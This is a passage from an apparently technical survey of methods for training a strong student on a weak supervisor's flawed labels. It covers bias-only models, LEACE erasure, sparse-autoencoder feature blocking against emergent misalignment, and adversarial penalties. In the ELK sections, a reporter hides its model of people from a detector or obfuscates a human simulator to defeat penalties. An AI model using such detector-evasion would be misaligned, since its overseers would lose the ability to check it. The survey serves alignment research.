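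Their remedy multiplies log b by a factor that the student computes for each input, which lets the student switch off the bias-only model. This raised accuracy in that test from 71.9% to 75.8%. On other datasets the factor drifted toward zero and the student went back to learning the bias, so they added a penalty to keep the bias-only model in use. This version produced the paper's largest gain, raising accuracy on questions about images from 39.2% to 52.1%, compared with 39.9% for the plain product. However, they chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

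### Obtaining the bias-only model

A developer who knows which cue misleads the supervisor can build the bias-only model from that cue alone. This is the cleanest option, but it corrects only the errors that cue causes. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a bias-only model whose input was just the hypothesis, accuracy on HANS fell by 1.5 points, because that model could not detect words shared with the premise. Multiplying in the predictions of a separate bias-only model for each shortcut improved accuracy on both challenge sets.

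A very small language model can find cues that nobody has named. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-million-parameter model on MNLI and examined 1,000 of its most confident mistakes. About 86% of them fitted one of two known shortcuts, negation or shared words. With the small model as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails. It fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where the shortcut works, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI.

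The bias-only model can also be a briefly trained copy of the student. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, added an artificial cue to MNLI and found that BERT learned it early in training, before it learned much else. They trained a copy on a small random sample for several passes, so that it relied on surface cues and made confident predictions. Using this copy as the bias model raised the student's HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same gain as with hand-picked cues, but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, avoided the separate copy by building the bias model on the student's shallow layers and training both together.

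With weak labels, this approach assumes that the briefly trained copy learns the supervisor's errors before the truth, whereas early stopping assumes the opposite. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* learned the truth first when it had plenty of labels. Using an early version of that student as the bias-only model would therefore subtract the truth and leave the mistakes. Small models raise the same concern, because they may most easily learn the part of the task that the supervisor gets right.

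Known supervisor errors could help to separate bias from useful evidence. Suppose that longer replies really are better in 80% of pairs, with the supervisor's habits as before. A length-only model would then give the longer reply an 88% chance of being preferred, and subtracting all of that would discard useful evidence. A developer with a sample of checked answers could subtract only the excess over 80%, measured in log-odds. This is equivalent to subtracting a bias-only model that gives the longer reply about a 65% chance. But people can check only the questions they are able to answer, and the supervisor may rely more heavily on length for the rest.

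### Too weak or too strong

In the first length example, where longer replies are better in half of all pairs, the student favors the better reply every time if the bias-only model gives the longer reply a probability between 60% and 95%. Below 60%, the subtraction is too small, and the student still favors the longer reply when it is worse. Above 95%, the student favors the shorter reply even when the longer one is better.

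The method also fails if the bias-only model's log-odds equal the supervisor's on every question, because the difference is then always zero and the student stays at 50%. In an extreme case, Burns et al. put the supervisor's answer in every prompt. A bias-only model that read only that answer would predict every label, leaving the student nothing to learn. He et al. note the same limit for their method, in which the student's gradient is zero when the bias-only model predicts every training label perfectly.

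They also tested bias-only models of increasing strength. The table shows the student's accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data. ESIM is an older, less capable network than BERT.

| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | ESIM as student | BERT as student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| Hand-picked cues | 76.7% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| All the words, without their order | 81.2% | 62.3% | 84.7% |

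The strongest bias-only model was only seven points less accurate than ESIM, and subtracting it lowered ESIM's accuracy by 26 points. BERT's accuracy fell by six points, presumably because BERT could learn more that the bias-only model couldn't. This is mildly encouraging for a student much more capable than its supervisor, because the student should have more left to learn after the subtraction.

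Even BERT can fail if the bias-only model is too large. When Sanh and colleagues enlarged that model from 4 million to 41 million parameters, BERT scored 28% on MNLI, below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. It was right on 97% of the HANS pairs where the shared-words shortcut fails and 3% of those where the shortcut works, so it had learned the reverse of the shortcut. The larger bias-only model was right with high confidence on more of the training examples, which left BERT to learn mostly from the exceptions. A bias-only model can also become overconfident by memorizing examples, so Utama and colleagues used their shallow copy's predictions only on examples it hadn't trained on.

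A developer can weaken the subtraction. Sanh and colleagues added some of the ordinary loss back, which raised MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3% but cut accuracy on the hard HANS pairs from 56.4% to 41.4%. Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the bias-only model's probabilities during training, with a similar trade-off. Choosing how much to subtract requires correct labels. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their models on other datasets, they set the strength of the subtraction separately for each one, using labeled examples from it. With weak labels, agreement with the supervisor is misleading, because weakening the subtraction usually increases agreement whether or not the student becomes more accurate.

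### Evidence with flawed labels

The closest test to weak supervision comes from reward modeling, where human judges tend to favor longer replies. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) combined a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 560-million-parameter bias expert, and trained the smaller model at about three times the learning rate so that it would learn the length bias. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in models that score mathematical reasoning, adds that this bias expert received perturbed text. Since preference data has no independent answer key, a weaker link between reward and length doesn't prove that the rewards are closer to the truth.

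Later work on length bias often subtracts the bias more directly. *CoLD* describes one method that subtracts the average reward of replies of similar length from each reply's reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a separate model to predict reward from length and penalizes the reward model for any correlation with those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Unlike product-of-experts training, this method penalizes the correlation even where longer replies are better, although the usual preference loss counteracts this penalty.

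Recent work on language models has mostly moved away from the product itself. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) removes the bias from the training data and then fine-tunes normally. It reports that there was no existing automatic method of debiasing large language models through training to compare against. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) detects the bias by finding unwanted factors, such as political slant, in the weights that an ordinary fine-tuning run changed. It argues for removing a factor's correlation with the task but keeping the factor, because the pretrained model may need it. He et al. (2019) gave much the same reason for correcting the link between cue and label and leaving the cue in the input.

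A recent test of a method called product of experts adds little evidence. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a 14-million-parameter model on SNLI. The model's agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%. Despite the title, the method reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. The paper also gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 45.8% and 57.7%, so it's hard to tell how much bias was left.

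There appears to be no published experiment that trains a student this way on a weaker language model's labels and measures how much of the gap it recovers. The gains in language inference don't show that the method would work with a weak supervisor, because the labels there were correct, so every exception to the shortcut taught the student something true. A weak supervisor's exceptions may be mistakes, and the method makes the student learn more from them. The most similar method tested on a weak model's labels comes from Anthropic's automated search. It learns when the weak label is likely to be wrong and drops that error model at test time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that this method reached a PGR of 0.78.

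## Erasing internal features that identify the supervisor or its errors

Product-of-experts training discounts the labels that a cue predicts but leaves the cue in the student's activations. Concept erasure removes it. The developer finds directions in the activations that predict who labeled an item, or whether the label is wrong, and deletes them before or during fine-tuning so that the student can't base its answers on them.

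### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure succeeds when no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this happens exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the classifier can't do better than it would if every item's activation equaled its class average. If the class averages are all the same, every item would then get the same scores, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess.

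The paper also gives a formula for the edit. If x is an activation and μ is the average over all items, the edited activation is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result changes the activations as little, in mean squared distance, as any linear edit that meets the guarantee can. Erasing a yes-or-no concept removes one direction.

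A single edit is enough if the developer freezes the network and trains only a classifier on top. In a deep network, later layers may recompute the concept, so LEACE's "concept scrubbing" fits an eraser to each layer in turn, using activations already edited at the earlier layers. If fine-tuning changes the weights, the activations change too, and the developer has to keep refitting the erasers.

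### When the truth and the cue overlap

Suppose a student has a feature t that indicates the truth and a feature c that misleads the supervisor. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A linear classifier could partly predict c from t, so LEACE has to edit both to erase c. It sets c to zero and replaces t with t − 0.6c, which leaves 64% of the truth feature's variance (1 − 0.6² = 0.64).

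If the correlation is r, the share left is 1 − r². The last column of the table assumes that both features are normally distributed, that the right answer is "yes" whenever t is positive, and that the student answers from what is left.

| Correlation | Variance of truth feature left | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 55% |
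| 1 | 0% | 50% |

Erasure can make the student less accurate than copying the supervisor would. If the supervisor answers "yes" whenever the sum of the truth t and the cue c is positive, it is right 85% of the time, but the student is right only 80% of the time after erasure. At this correlation between t and c, erasure beats copying only if the supervisor gives the cue more than about 2.1 times as much weight as the truth.

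The developer can avoid this loss by fitting the eraser on a balanced set of items, where the truth and the cue are uncorrelated. The eraser then removes only c. The guarantee no longer covers the rest of the data, where a classifier could still partly guess the cue from the truth, but that is harmless if the student answers from t. Building a balanced set requires knowing both the cue and the right answers.

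### Deciding what to erase

The erased feature has to separate the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers. Erasing the supervisor's answer itself is useless, because if no linear classifier can predict the weak labels from the edited activations, a linear student trained on those labels learns nothing.

A trusted set with known errors provides that separation, but a tag for "this label is wrong" can still fail. Suppose the supervisor always prefers the longer of two replies, and length is unrelated to quality. The label is wrong when the longer reply is worse, so the error depends on the combination of "the first reply is longer" and "the first reply is better", and neither predicts it alone. Unless the network has a separate feature for that combination, the average activations for right and wrong labels are already equal and LEACE changes nothing.

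A better target for erasure is the supervisor's label among items with the same correct answer. Among pairs where the first reply is better, this supervisor chooses the first reply only when it is longer, so its label shows whether the first reply is longer. The trusted set must be large enough to estimate the averages well, since a few hundred items may not reveal a weak cue among thousands of activations. It must also contain the kinds of error that matter, including errors on questions people find hard to check.

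A developer can tag each item with the supervisor who labeled it without knowing the correct answer, but erasing the supervisor's identity with these tags requires activations that contain some information about who labeled what. If the developer assigned items at random and left names out of the prompts, the activations contain no such information to erase. If each supervisor labeled a different topic, erasure also removes information about the topic. If the prompt names the supervisor, erasure keeps the student from detecting the name, so the student will fit the average of the supervisors' labels, which is wrong wherever most of them are wrong.

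Items that two supervisors labeled differently are more informative because they point to what one supervisor relies on and the other doesn't. Finding them requires paying for duplicate labels, and they don't reveal errors the supervisors share.

**Human inspection** requires neither correct answers nor tags, but someone has to understand the features and recognize which ones are irrelevant.

### Features a person judges irrelevant

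Sparse autoencoders make such inspection possible. These auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses them in a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features that most affect a classifier's output and sets to zero any that are irrelevant to the task.

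The test of SHIFT used a classifier that reads short biographies and decides whether the subject is a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model. A person judged 55 features irrelevant. The table gives percent accuracy on balanced test data. The "worst group" is the combination of gender and profession for which the classifier was least accurate.

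| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

LEACE would have failed if the developer had fitted it to that training set. Gender and profession have identical labels there, so erasing one erases every linear trace of the other. SHIFT worked because a person could interpret the features separately, even though the labels couldn't distinguish gender from profession.

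Marks and colleagues connect this to human feedback, where "the overseer approves" and "the behavior is good" may fit the training labels equally well. But every profession label in their experiment was correct, so it tested an analogous bias rather than supervisor errors. Gender is also easy to recognize as irrelevant, whereas an inspector who shares the supervisor's belief that longer replies are better would keep the length feature.

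Later work automates some of the inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) selects features with either a language-model judge or a probe trained to predict gender. The probe requires gender labels, so someone must already have identified the bias. *SAEBench* (2025) found that features selected with probes matched the intended concept according to both human and language-model judges. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still has a person pick the gender features, but its method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

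### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened on features during training. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. Afterward, 40% of its answers to general test questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

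They chose the features to block in three steps:

1. Compare the original and misaligned models, and list the features whose average activation changed most.
2. Add each feature to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned model to see whether that reduces it.
3. Rank the features that pass by how strongly they affect behavior before the text becomes incoherent, and keep the best 20.

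They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. The penalty applies only when one of the 20 features moves past its original activation in the direction associated with misalignment, and it grows with the square of the excess. The method therefore blocks features from strengthening but doesn't erase them.

On financial advice, a moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with little effect on coherence. A much stronger penalty cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one cut misalignment from 38% to 3% and left coherence almost unchanged.

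Blocking the same 20 features also worked when the training data was bad advice on other subjects or insecure code. At one penalty strength, blocking reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Blocking gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty toward the original model, the kind of anchor described earlier. Penalizing random features didn't give the same benefit.

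With further training, the misalignment gradually returned. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's, the misalignment disappeared, so the model was probably using other features at or before that layer. Blocking those features as well kept misalignment lower.

The training answers were wrong, as some weak labels are, but the experiment didn't test whether a student could overcome them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted the model to keep giving the bad advice it was trained to give, without the behavior spreading. The model mostly kept giving that advice, and its performance on the training task fell by about 4%. A student with a weak supervisor would instead have to answer correctly on the task whose labels were wrong.

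Finding the features also required a model that was already misaligned and a judge that could recognize misalignment. A developer could compare a naive student with its pretrained version in the same way, but the features for truth and for error would both change. Telling them apart would again require known errors.

### Models that answer falsely for "Bob"

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for instance, a model with Bob in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

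The models still represented the truth on Bob's prompts. With the best method, linear probes trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones recovered 75%. The probes worked best on the middle layers, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output.

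This is encouraging for erasure, because a student that can't use the error features would still have the truth available. A detector could also use the activations to identify when a model was answering as Bob. It had seen only Alice's easy questions, but given a random pair of hard questions, one from Alice and one from Bob, it picked out Bob's about 95% of the time.

Mallen and colleagues used LEACE only to stop unsupervised probes from merely detecting whether the prompt ended in a positive or a negative answer. No one appears to have published an experiment that erases the features behind Bob's errors and measures whether the model then answers truthfully. Erasing only Bob's name might not be enough, since the model would then have no way to tell which of the two sets of answers to give.

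Such an experiment would also need to find the features that the model uses, because a direction in its activations can predict an error well without causing it. Mallen and colleagues reversed activations along different probe directions. Reversing them along the difference between the average "true" and "false" activations changed the model's answers far more than reversing them along the direction that a logistic regression found.

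### What survives erasure

LEACE's guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and to averages over the whole dataset. A bias can return without violating it, as the paper's test on biographies shows. A classifier using BERT's activations recognized men's and women's true professions at different rates. Erasing gender from the activations cut that gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier on the edited activations brought the gap back up to 0.158.

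The refitted classifier was still linear, so it didn't rely on a nonlinear trace of gender. A likely explanation is that men and women can have equal averages overall while differences remain within groups, such as between male and female nurses. Fine-tuning a student after erasure resembles the refitted case, because the student can adapt to any information left after erasure.

A deep network can also learn from the nonlinear traces that linear erasure leaves behind. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed all linear information about an image's class from the image and then trained networks to predict the class. If the class stands for a supervisor's error, this tests whether a student can still learn the error after erasure. The networks still learned, but more slowly and with a higher final loss. On standardized images, a measure of how hard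 the data was to learn rose by 19% for a simple network and by only 2% for ConvNeXt V2, a more modern one.

Removing more information sometimes made the classes easier for networks to tell apart. A stronger method, QLEACE, equalizes the classes' variances and correlations as well as their averages. It edits each class differently, and some networks learned to recognize the edits. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images.

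Quirke and Belrose conclude that LEACE reliably makes a feature less salient. That could still help if the student then learns the supervisor's errors late enough for early stopping to work, though nobody seems to have tested LEACE with early stopping on weak labels. Better erasers may also be possible. AI agents have invented some that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally small edits, according to d_model's *discovering concept editing algorithms with llm agents*.

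### The mind-blindness proposal

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions to the ELK problem and received 197 proposals. One proposal, which earned an honorable mention, was to make the reporter "mind-blind", so that it contains no model of what a person would believe.

The proposal first trains a human simulator, which takes the predictor's internal state and predicts how a person would answer a question and explain the answer. Another model, the detector, is trained to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's activations. The reporter is trained both to answer questions correctly and to make the detector fail. The penalty applies to the reporter's internal state because a reporter could easily produce outputs that make it look bad at predicting people.

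Unlike LEACE, this approach doesn't need a list of known errors, because it targets everything involved in simulating a person. But that makes the overlap between truth and human belief a serious problem. If people judge 95% of scenes correctly, an honest reporter's answer predicts theirs 95% of the time. In the training scenes, people are supposed to be right every time, so a reporter that answers correctly necessarily reveals what people would say. Targeting the simulator's activations instead of its answers reduces this conflict, but finding the truth and simulating a person may still rely on many of the same features, such as where the diamond appears to be.

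The reporter might also keep its model of the person in a form the detector can't read, which is a general risk of training against a detector.

Even a perfect eraser could remove too much, because many legitimate tasks require knowing what people believe. A tutor has to work out why a pupil made a mistake, and an editor has to anticipate how a reader will misunderstand a sentence. LEACE's experiments with grammar show how much worse a model can perform after losing information it needs. Erasing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

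One supervisor's mistakes are a much narrower concept than parts of speech, so erasing that concept should harm the model's performance less. Mind-blindness also applies only to the reporter, so the predictor keeps its knowledge of people. But the reporter would do poorly on questions such as "Does the guard know that the diamond is gone?", whose correct answers depend on what someone believes.

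## Penalizing outputs that reveal where the supervisor errs

A developer can add an adversarial penalty instead of erasing chosen features. The penalty uses a second model, the adversary, to search for information about the supervisor's errors, and raises the student's loss when the adversary finds some. The mind-blindness proposal applied this kind of penalty to a reporter's activations. The method assumes that a student that hasn't learned the supervisor's mistakes will carry little information about them, but this is false in the simplest versions, because a student that has learned the truth can reveal more about the mistakes than one that copies them.

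### The objective and gradient reversal

Let f be the part of the student that turns a question x into activations, h the part that turns activations into an answer, and a the adversary. The developer needs some items on which the supervisor's errors are known, such as the trusted set described earlier. On those items, e is 1 if the weak label is wrong and 0 if it is right. The objective is

min over f and h, max over a: CE(weak label, h(f(x))) − λ CE(e, a(f(x))).

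The adversary appears only in the last term, so it maximizes the objective by predicting the errors as well as possible. The student minimizes the objective by fitting the weak labels and making the adversary predict the errors poorly. The developer can penalize the student's answers instead of its activations by giving the adversary h(f(x)) in place of f(x).

Gradient reversal, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced, trains both models in a single pass. The developer inserts a layer between the student's activations and the adversary that leaves the activations unchanged on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ. The adversary's weights then move to lower its loss, while the student's move to raise it.

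Suppose a small increase in one activation lowers the weak-label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning would increase the activation. With λ = 1, the reversed gradient from the adversary is larger than the weak-label gradient, so training decreases the activation. With λ = 0.5, the reversed gradient is only 0.15, so training still increases the activation, but more slowly.

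### What a truthful student reveals

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows that the best possible adversary's loss equals the uncertainty about its target that remains given its input. Apart from a constant, the penalty is therefore λ times the information that the adversary's input carries about the error. From this, one can calculate which student the penalty favors.

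Suppose that the right answer to half of all questions is "yes". The supervisor wrongly says "yes" to 30% of the questions whose answer is "no", and wrongly says "no" to 10% of those whose answer is "yes". It therefore errs on 20% of questions overall. An adversary who knows only this overall rate has 0.722 bits of uncertainty per question about whether the supervisor errs.

The chance that the supervisor erred is 10% if a truthful student answers "yes" and 30% if it answers "no". This leaves an average of 0.675 bits of uncertainty about whether the supervisor erred, so the answer gives 0.047 bits of information about the error. For an imitating student, the chances are 25% after "yes" and 12.5% after "no", which leaves an average of 0.704 bits of uncertainty, so its answer gives only 0.018 bits. The table also covers adversaries that see a label alongside the answer.

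| What the adversary sees | Bits about the error, truthful student | Bits about the error, imitating student |
|---|---|---|
| Student's answer and weak label | 0.722 | 0.018 |
| Student's answer only | 0.047 | 0.018 |
| Student's answer and correct label | 0.047 | 0.722 |

An adversary that sees the weak label can find every supervisor error by comparing the label with the truthful student's answer, because the two disagree exactly where the supervisor is wrong. An imitator's answer repeats the label, so it gives the adversary no new information. This version of the penalty therefore penalizes the truthful student most. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds in a theoretical analysis that the student's expected gain over its supervisor depends on how much the two disagree, so a penalty that suppresses disagreement also suppresses the gain.

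The same problem arises if the adversary is given the question and can predict the supervisor's answer. In the SmartVault example, the adversary can identify a human error from perfect-looking footage and the answer "the diamond is gone."

Showing the adversary only the student's answers makes the difference much smaller, but the imitator's penalty is still lower. The imitator also fits the weak labels better, so no value of λ gives the truthful student the lower loss.

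A theorem about fairness implies that a student with a perfect score on this penalty would have to make some mistakes. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that if a classifier's answers are independent of which of two groups a person belongs to, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of true "yes" answers. Here, the groups are the questions the supervisor gets right and those it gets wrong. The true answer is "yes" for 56% of the first group and 25% of the second, so the student's two error rates must add up to at least 31 percentage points. A student that is always right where the supervisor is right would have to copy at least 31% of the supervisor's mistakes.

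Other error rates can reverse the result. Suppose that 80% of the true answers are "yes" and the supervisor errs on 20% of the questions in each class. A truthful answer then carries no information about whether the supervisor erred, but an imitator's answer carries 0.18 bits, because half of its "no" answers are wrong. The penalty favors the truthful student, and once λ exceeds about 4 it outweighs the imitator's better fit to the labels. If the classes are balanced and the two error rates are equal, neither student's answers carry any information and the penalty doesn't distinguish them. A developer would therefore need to know the error rates to decide whether the penalty is safe.

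These figures are for a student that reveals only a "yes" or a "no". Probabilities reveal more, since a truthful student may be less confident on hard questions, where the supervisor also tends to err. The penalty would then discourage the student from showing which questions are hard. Activations reveal even more. If a reporter represents the fact that a thief has doctored the camera, that feature predicts human error very well, so the penalty pushes training toward removing it.

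### Versions that don't penalize the truth

An adversary given the correct label gets no further information from a truthful student's answer, whereas an imitator's answers reveal every error the supervisor made. Zhang and colleagues use this design for a fairness standard called equality of odds, which requires the classifier's answers to be independent of group membership among people with the same true label.

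With the supervisor from the table, a student that meets this standard can't use any information that distinguishes the supervisor's mistakes from its correct answers within a class. If the student represents the truth, it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the true answer is "yes" and 0.3 when it is "no". Rounding these probabilities gives the right answer every time. But the adversary needs a correct label for every question it uses, so the student could meet the standard on questions that someone can check and imitate the supervisor on the rest.

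Another option is to train a separate predictor of the supervisor's mistakes on the trusted set and then freeze it. It gives each weak label a probability m of being wrong, and the developer penalizes the student for agreeing with labels that are probably wrong. If p is the student's probability for the weak label, the loss on that item is

−log p + λmp.

When λm is above 1, this is smallest at p = 1/(λm). When λm is 1 or less, it is smallest when the student accepts the label fully. With λ = 4, the student favors the other answer whenever m is above 0.5, and m = 0.9 gives p = 0.28. Disagreeing with a wrong label now lowers the penalty, so training no longer rewards a truthful student for withholding the correct answer.

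The penalty's success then depends on the accuracy of m, and a developer with a good estimate of m may not need a penalty. On yes-or-no questions, it is simpler to train the student to give the weak label a probability of 1 − m. The developer can also drop the labels most likely to be wrong.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues dropped the suspect labels. They trained a small network on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, to predict from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They then used the network to choose labels on five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The student OLMo2-13B, which had barely improved with unfiltered weak labels, reached 80.9% with the filtered labels, 0.3 points below its score with correct ones. The network became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A human supervisor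 has no activations to read, so a predictor of human mistakes would have to rely on other evidence.

All these versions need some correct answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two possible worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and student, but different correct answers. The student's mean squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one world (4.25 versus 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 versus 11.25). The student disagrees with the supervisor by the same amount in both, so a penalty computed from the inputs and weak labels alone can't distinguish disagreement that reduces the error from disagreement that increases it.

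### Evidence from domain adaptation and fairness

Researchers developed adversarial penalties for problems with correct labels, such as domain adaptation, in which a developer has labels for one kind of data but wants a classifier for another. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained an adversary to guess which of two datasets an image came from. Training penalized the classifier when the adversary guessed correctly, so the classifier had to rely on features that the datasets shared.

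A classifier trained on plain handwritten digits was 52.3% accurate on digits blended with color photographs. Adding the penalty raised this to 76.7%, while training on correct labels for the blended images gave 96.0%. The penalty also raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers from 54.9% to 73.9% on handwritten digits, but it did not help a classifier trained on handwritten digits to read house numbers, where accuracy stayed around 25%. Gains on text were smaller. Across 12 pairs of product-review datasets, the largest improvement over an ordinary network was 2.2 percentage points, and the penalty slightly lowered accuracy on two pairs.

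In fairness research, the adversary usually predicts a personal attribute such as sex or race. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, while an adversary that also saw the correct label tried to predict the person's sex. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal, partly because the classifier made more mistakes on some groups. It missed 43% of high-earning men, up from 37%, and wrongly classified 6.5% of lower-earning women as high earners, up from 2.5%.

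Training was also difficult. Reversing the adversary's gradient doesn't guarantee that a step will hurt the adversary, because the gradient from the main task may help it more. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the part of the main gradient that would help the adversary. They also had to increase the penalty's weight during training, because the models had often ended up closer to independence from sex than to equality of odds. With weak labels, a similar failure would replace the version that favors the truth with one that may penalize it. Developers can still use the method through the Fairlearn toolkit, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, documents that implementation.

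More seriously, information can remain in a network after the adversary can no longer detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on tweets while training an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, or chance. They then froze each network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its activations. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy, in percent.

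| Main task and hidden attribute | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The penalty removed some of the information, but far less than one would infer from the adversary's failure. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries removed somewhat more, but none removed all of it. With λ above 5, the network stopped learning its main task. Periodically restarting the adversary did not help further.

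Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment with flawed labels in *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations*. They used labels from crowd workers to train a model to find names of people, songs, brands and products in Chinese text. An adversary tried to identify the worker from the labels and a shared set of features, and training adjusted those features to prevent this. The system scored higher than the baselines. But its penalty targets the workers' identities rather than their errors, so mistakes that all the workers make could survive because they wouldn't help the adversary. The adversary also sees the workers' labels, which brings back the earlier problem. If one worker habitually labels brands as products, features that represent the true category make that worker easier to identify.

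No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply an adversarial penalty to a student trained on a weaker model's labels. The closest recent work is the label filtering by Uzunoğlu and colleagues.

### Rejecting reporters that help to predict people

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe several proposals that, like mind-blindness, look for signs that a reporter contains a model of how people reason. An auxiliary model could try to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations. The developer could also measure how much the reporter would have to change to predict human behavior well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict it.

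Each proposal needs a test that distinguishes predicting what people would say from answering correctly, since an honest reporter also gives the answers people expect in simple scenes. The developer could test whether the reporter helps to predict what people say when they are unsure, because the training data leaves those cases out. The developer could also test whether it helps to predict how confident people are.

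The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator. Any program can be rewritten in a more complicated form that gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to another purpose. The extreme case is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would make a reporter useless for almost anything except running it. Simpler obfuscation would defeat the proposals in the contest. The auxiliary model could in principle undo the obfuscation, but that may be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, in which case access to the reporter gives it no advantage.

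The disguise makes imitation more complex and slower to compute, but the penalty helps only if this added complexity and computation outweigh the direct translator's disadvantage. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, an obfuscated simulator can still be simpler and faster than the direct translator.

The counterexample shows that such a reporter could exist, which is enough to fail the worst-case standard, but not that ordinary training would find one. Elazar and Goldberg's experiment is evidence that training can produce a milder version. Their networks kept information in a form that one adversary couldn't use, but a new classifier of the same design could recover some of it.

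A related strategy from Christiano and colleagues would penalize a reporter according to the number of predictors it works with. The human simulator uses only the predicted video, so it would work with many predictors. The direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world, and would give nonsense if that representation changed. But a human simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense with any other. This check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built from a few physical laws might. Two contest entries would also have penalized reporters that a developer could easily convert to work with other predictors, but obfuscation defeats this too.

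### Rewarding answers that depend on the internal state

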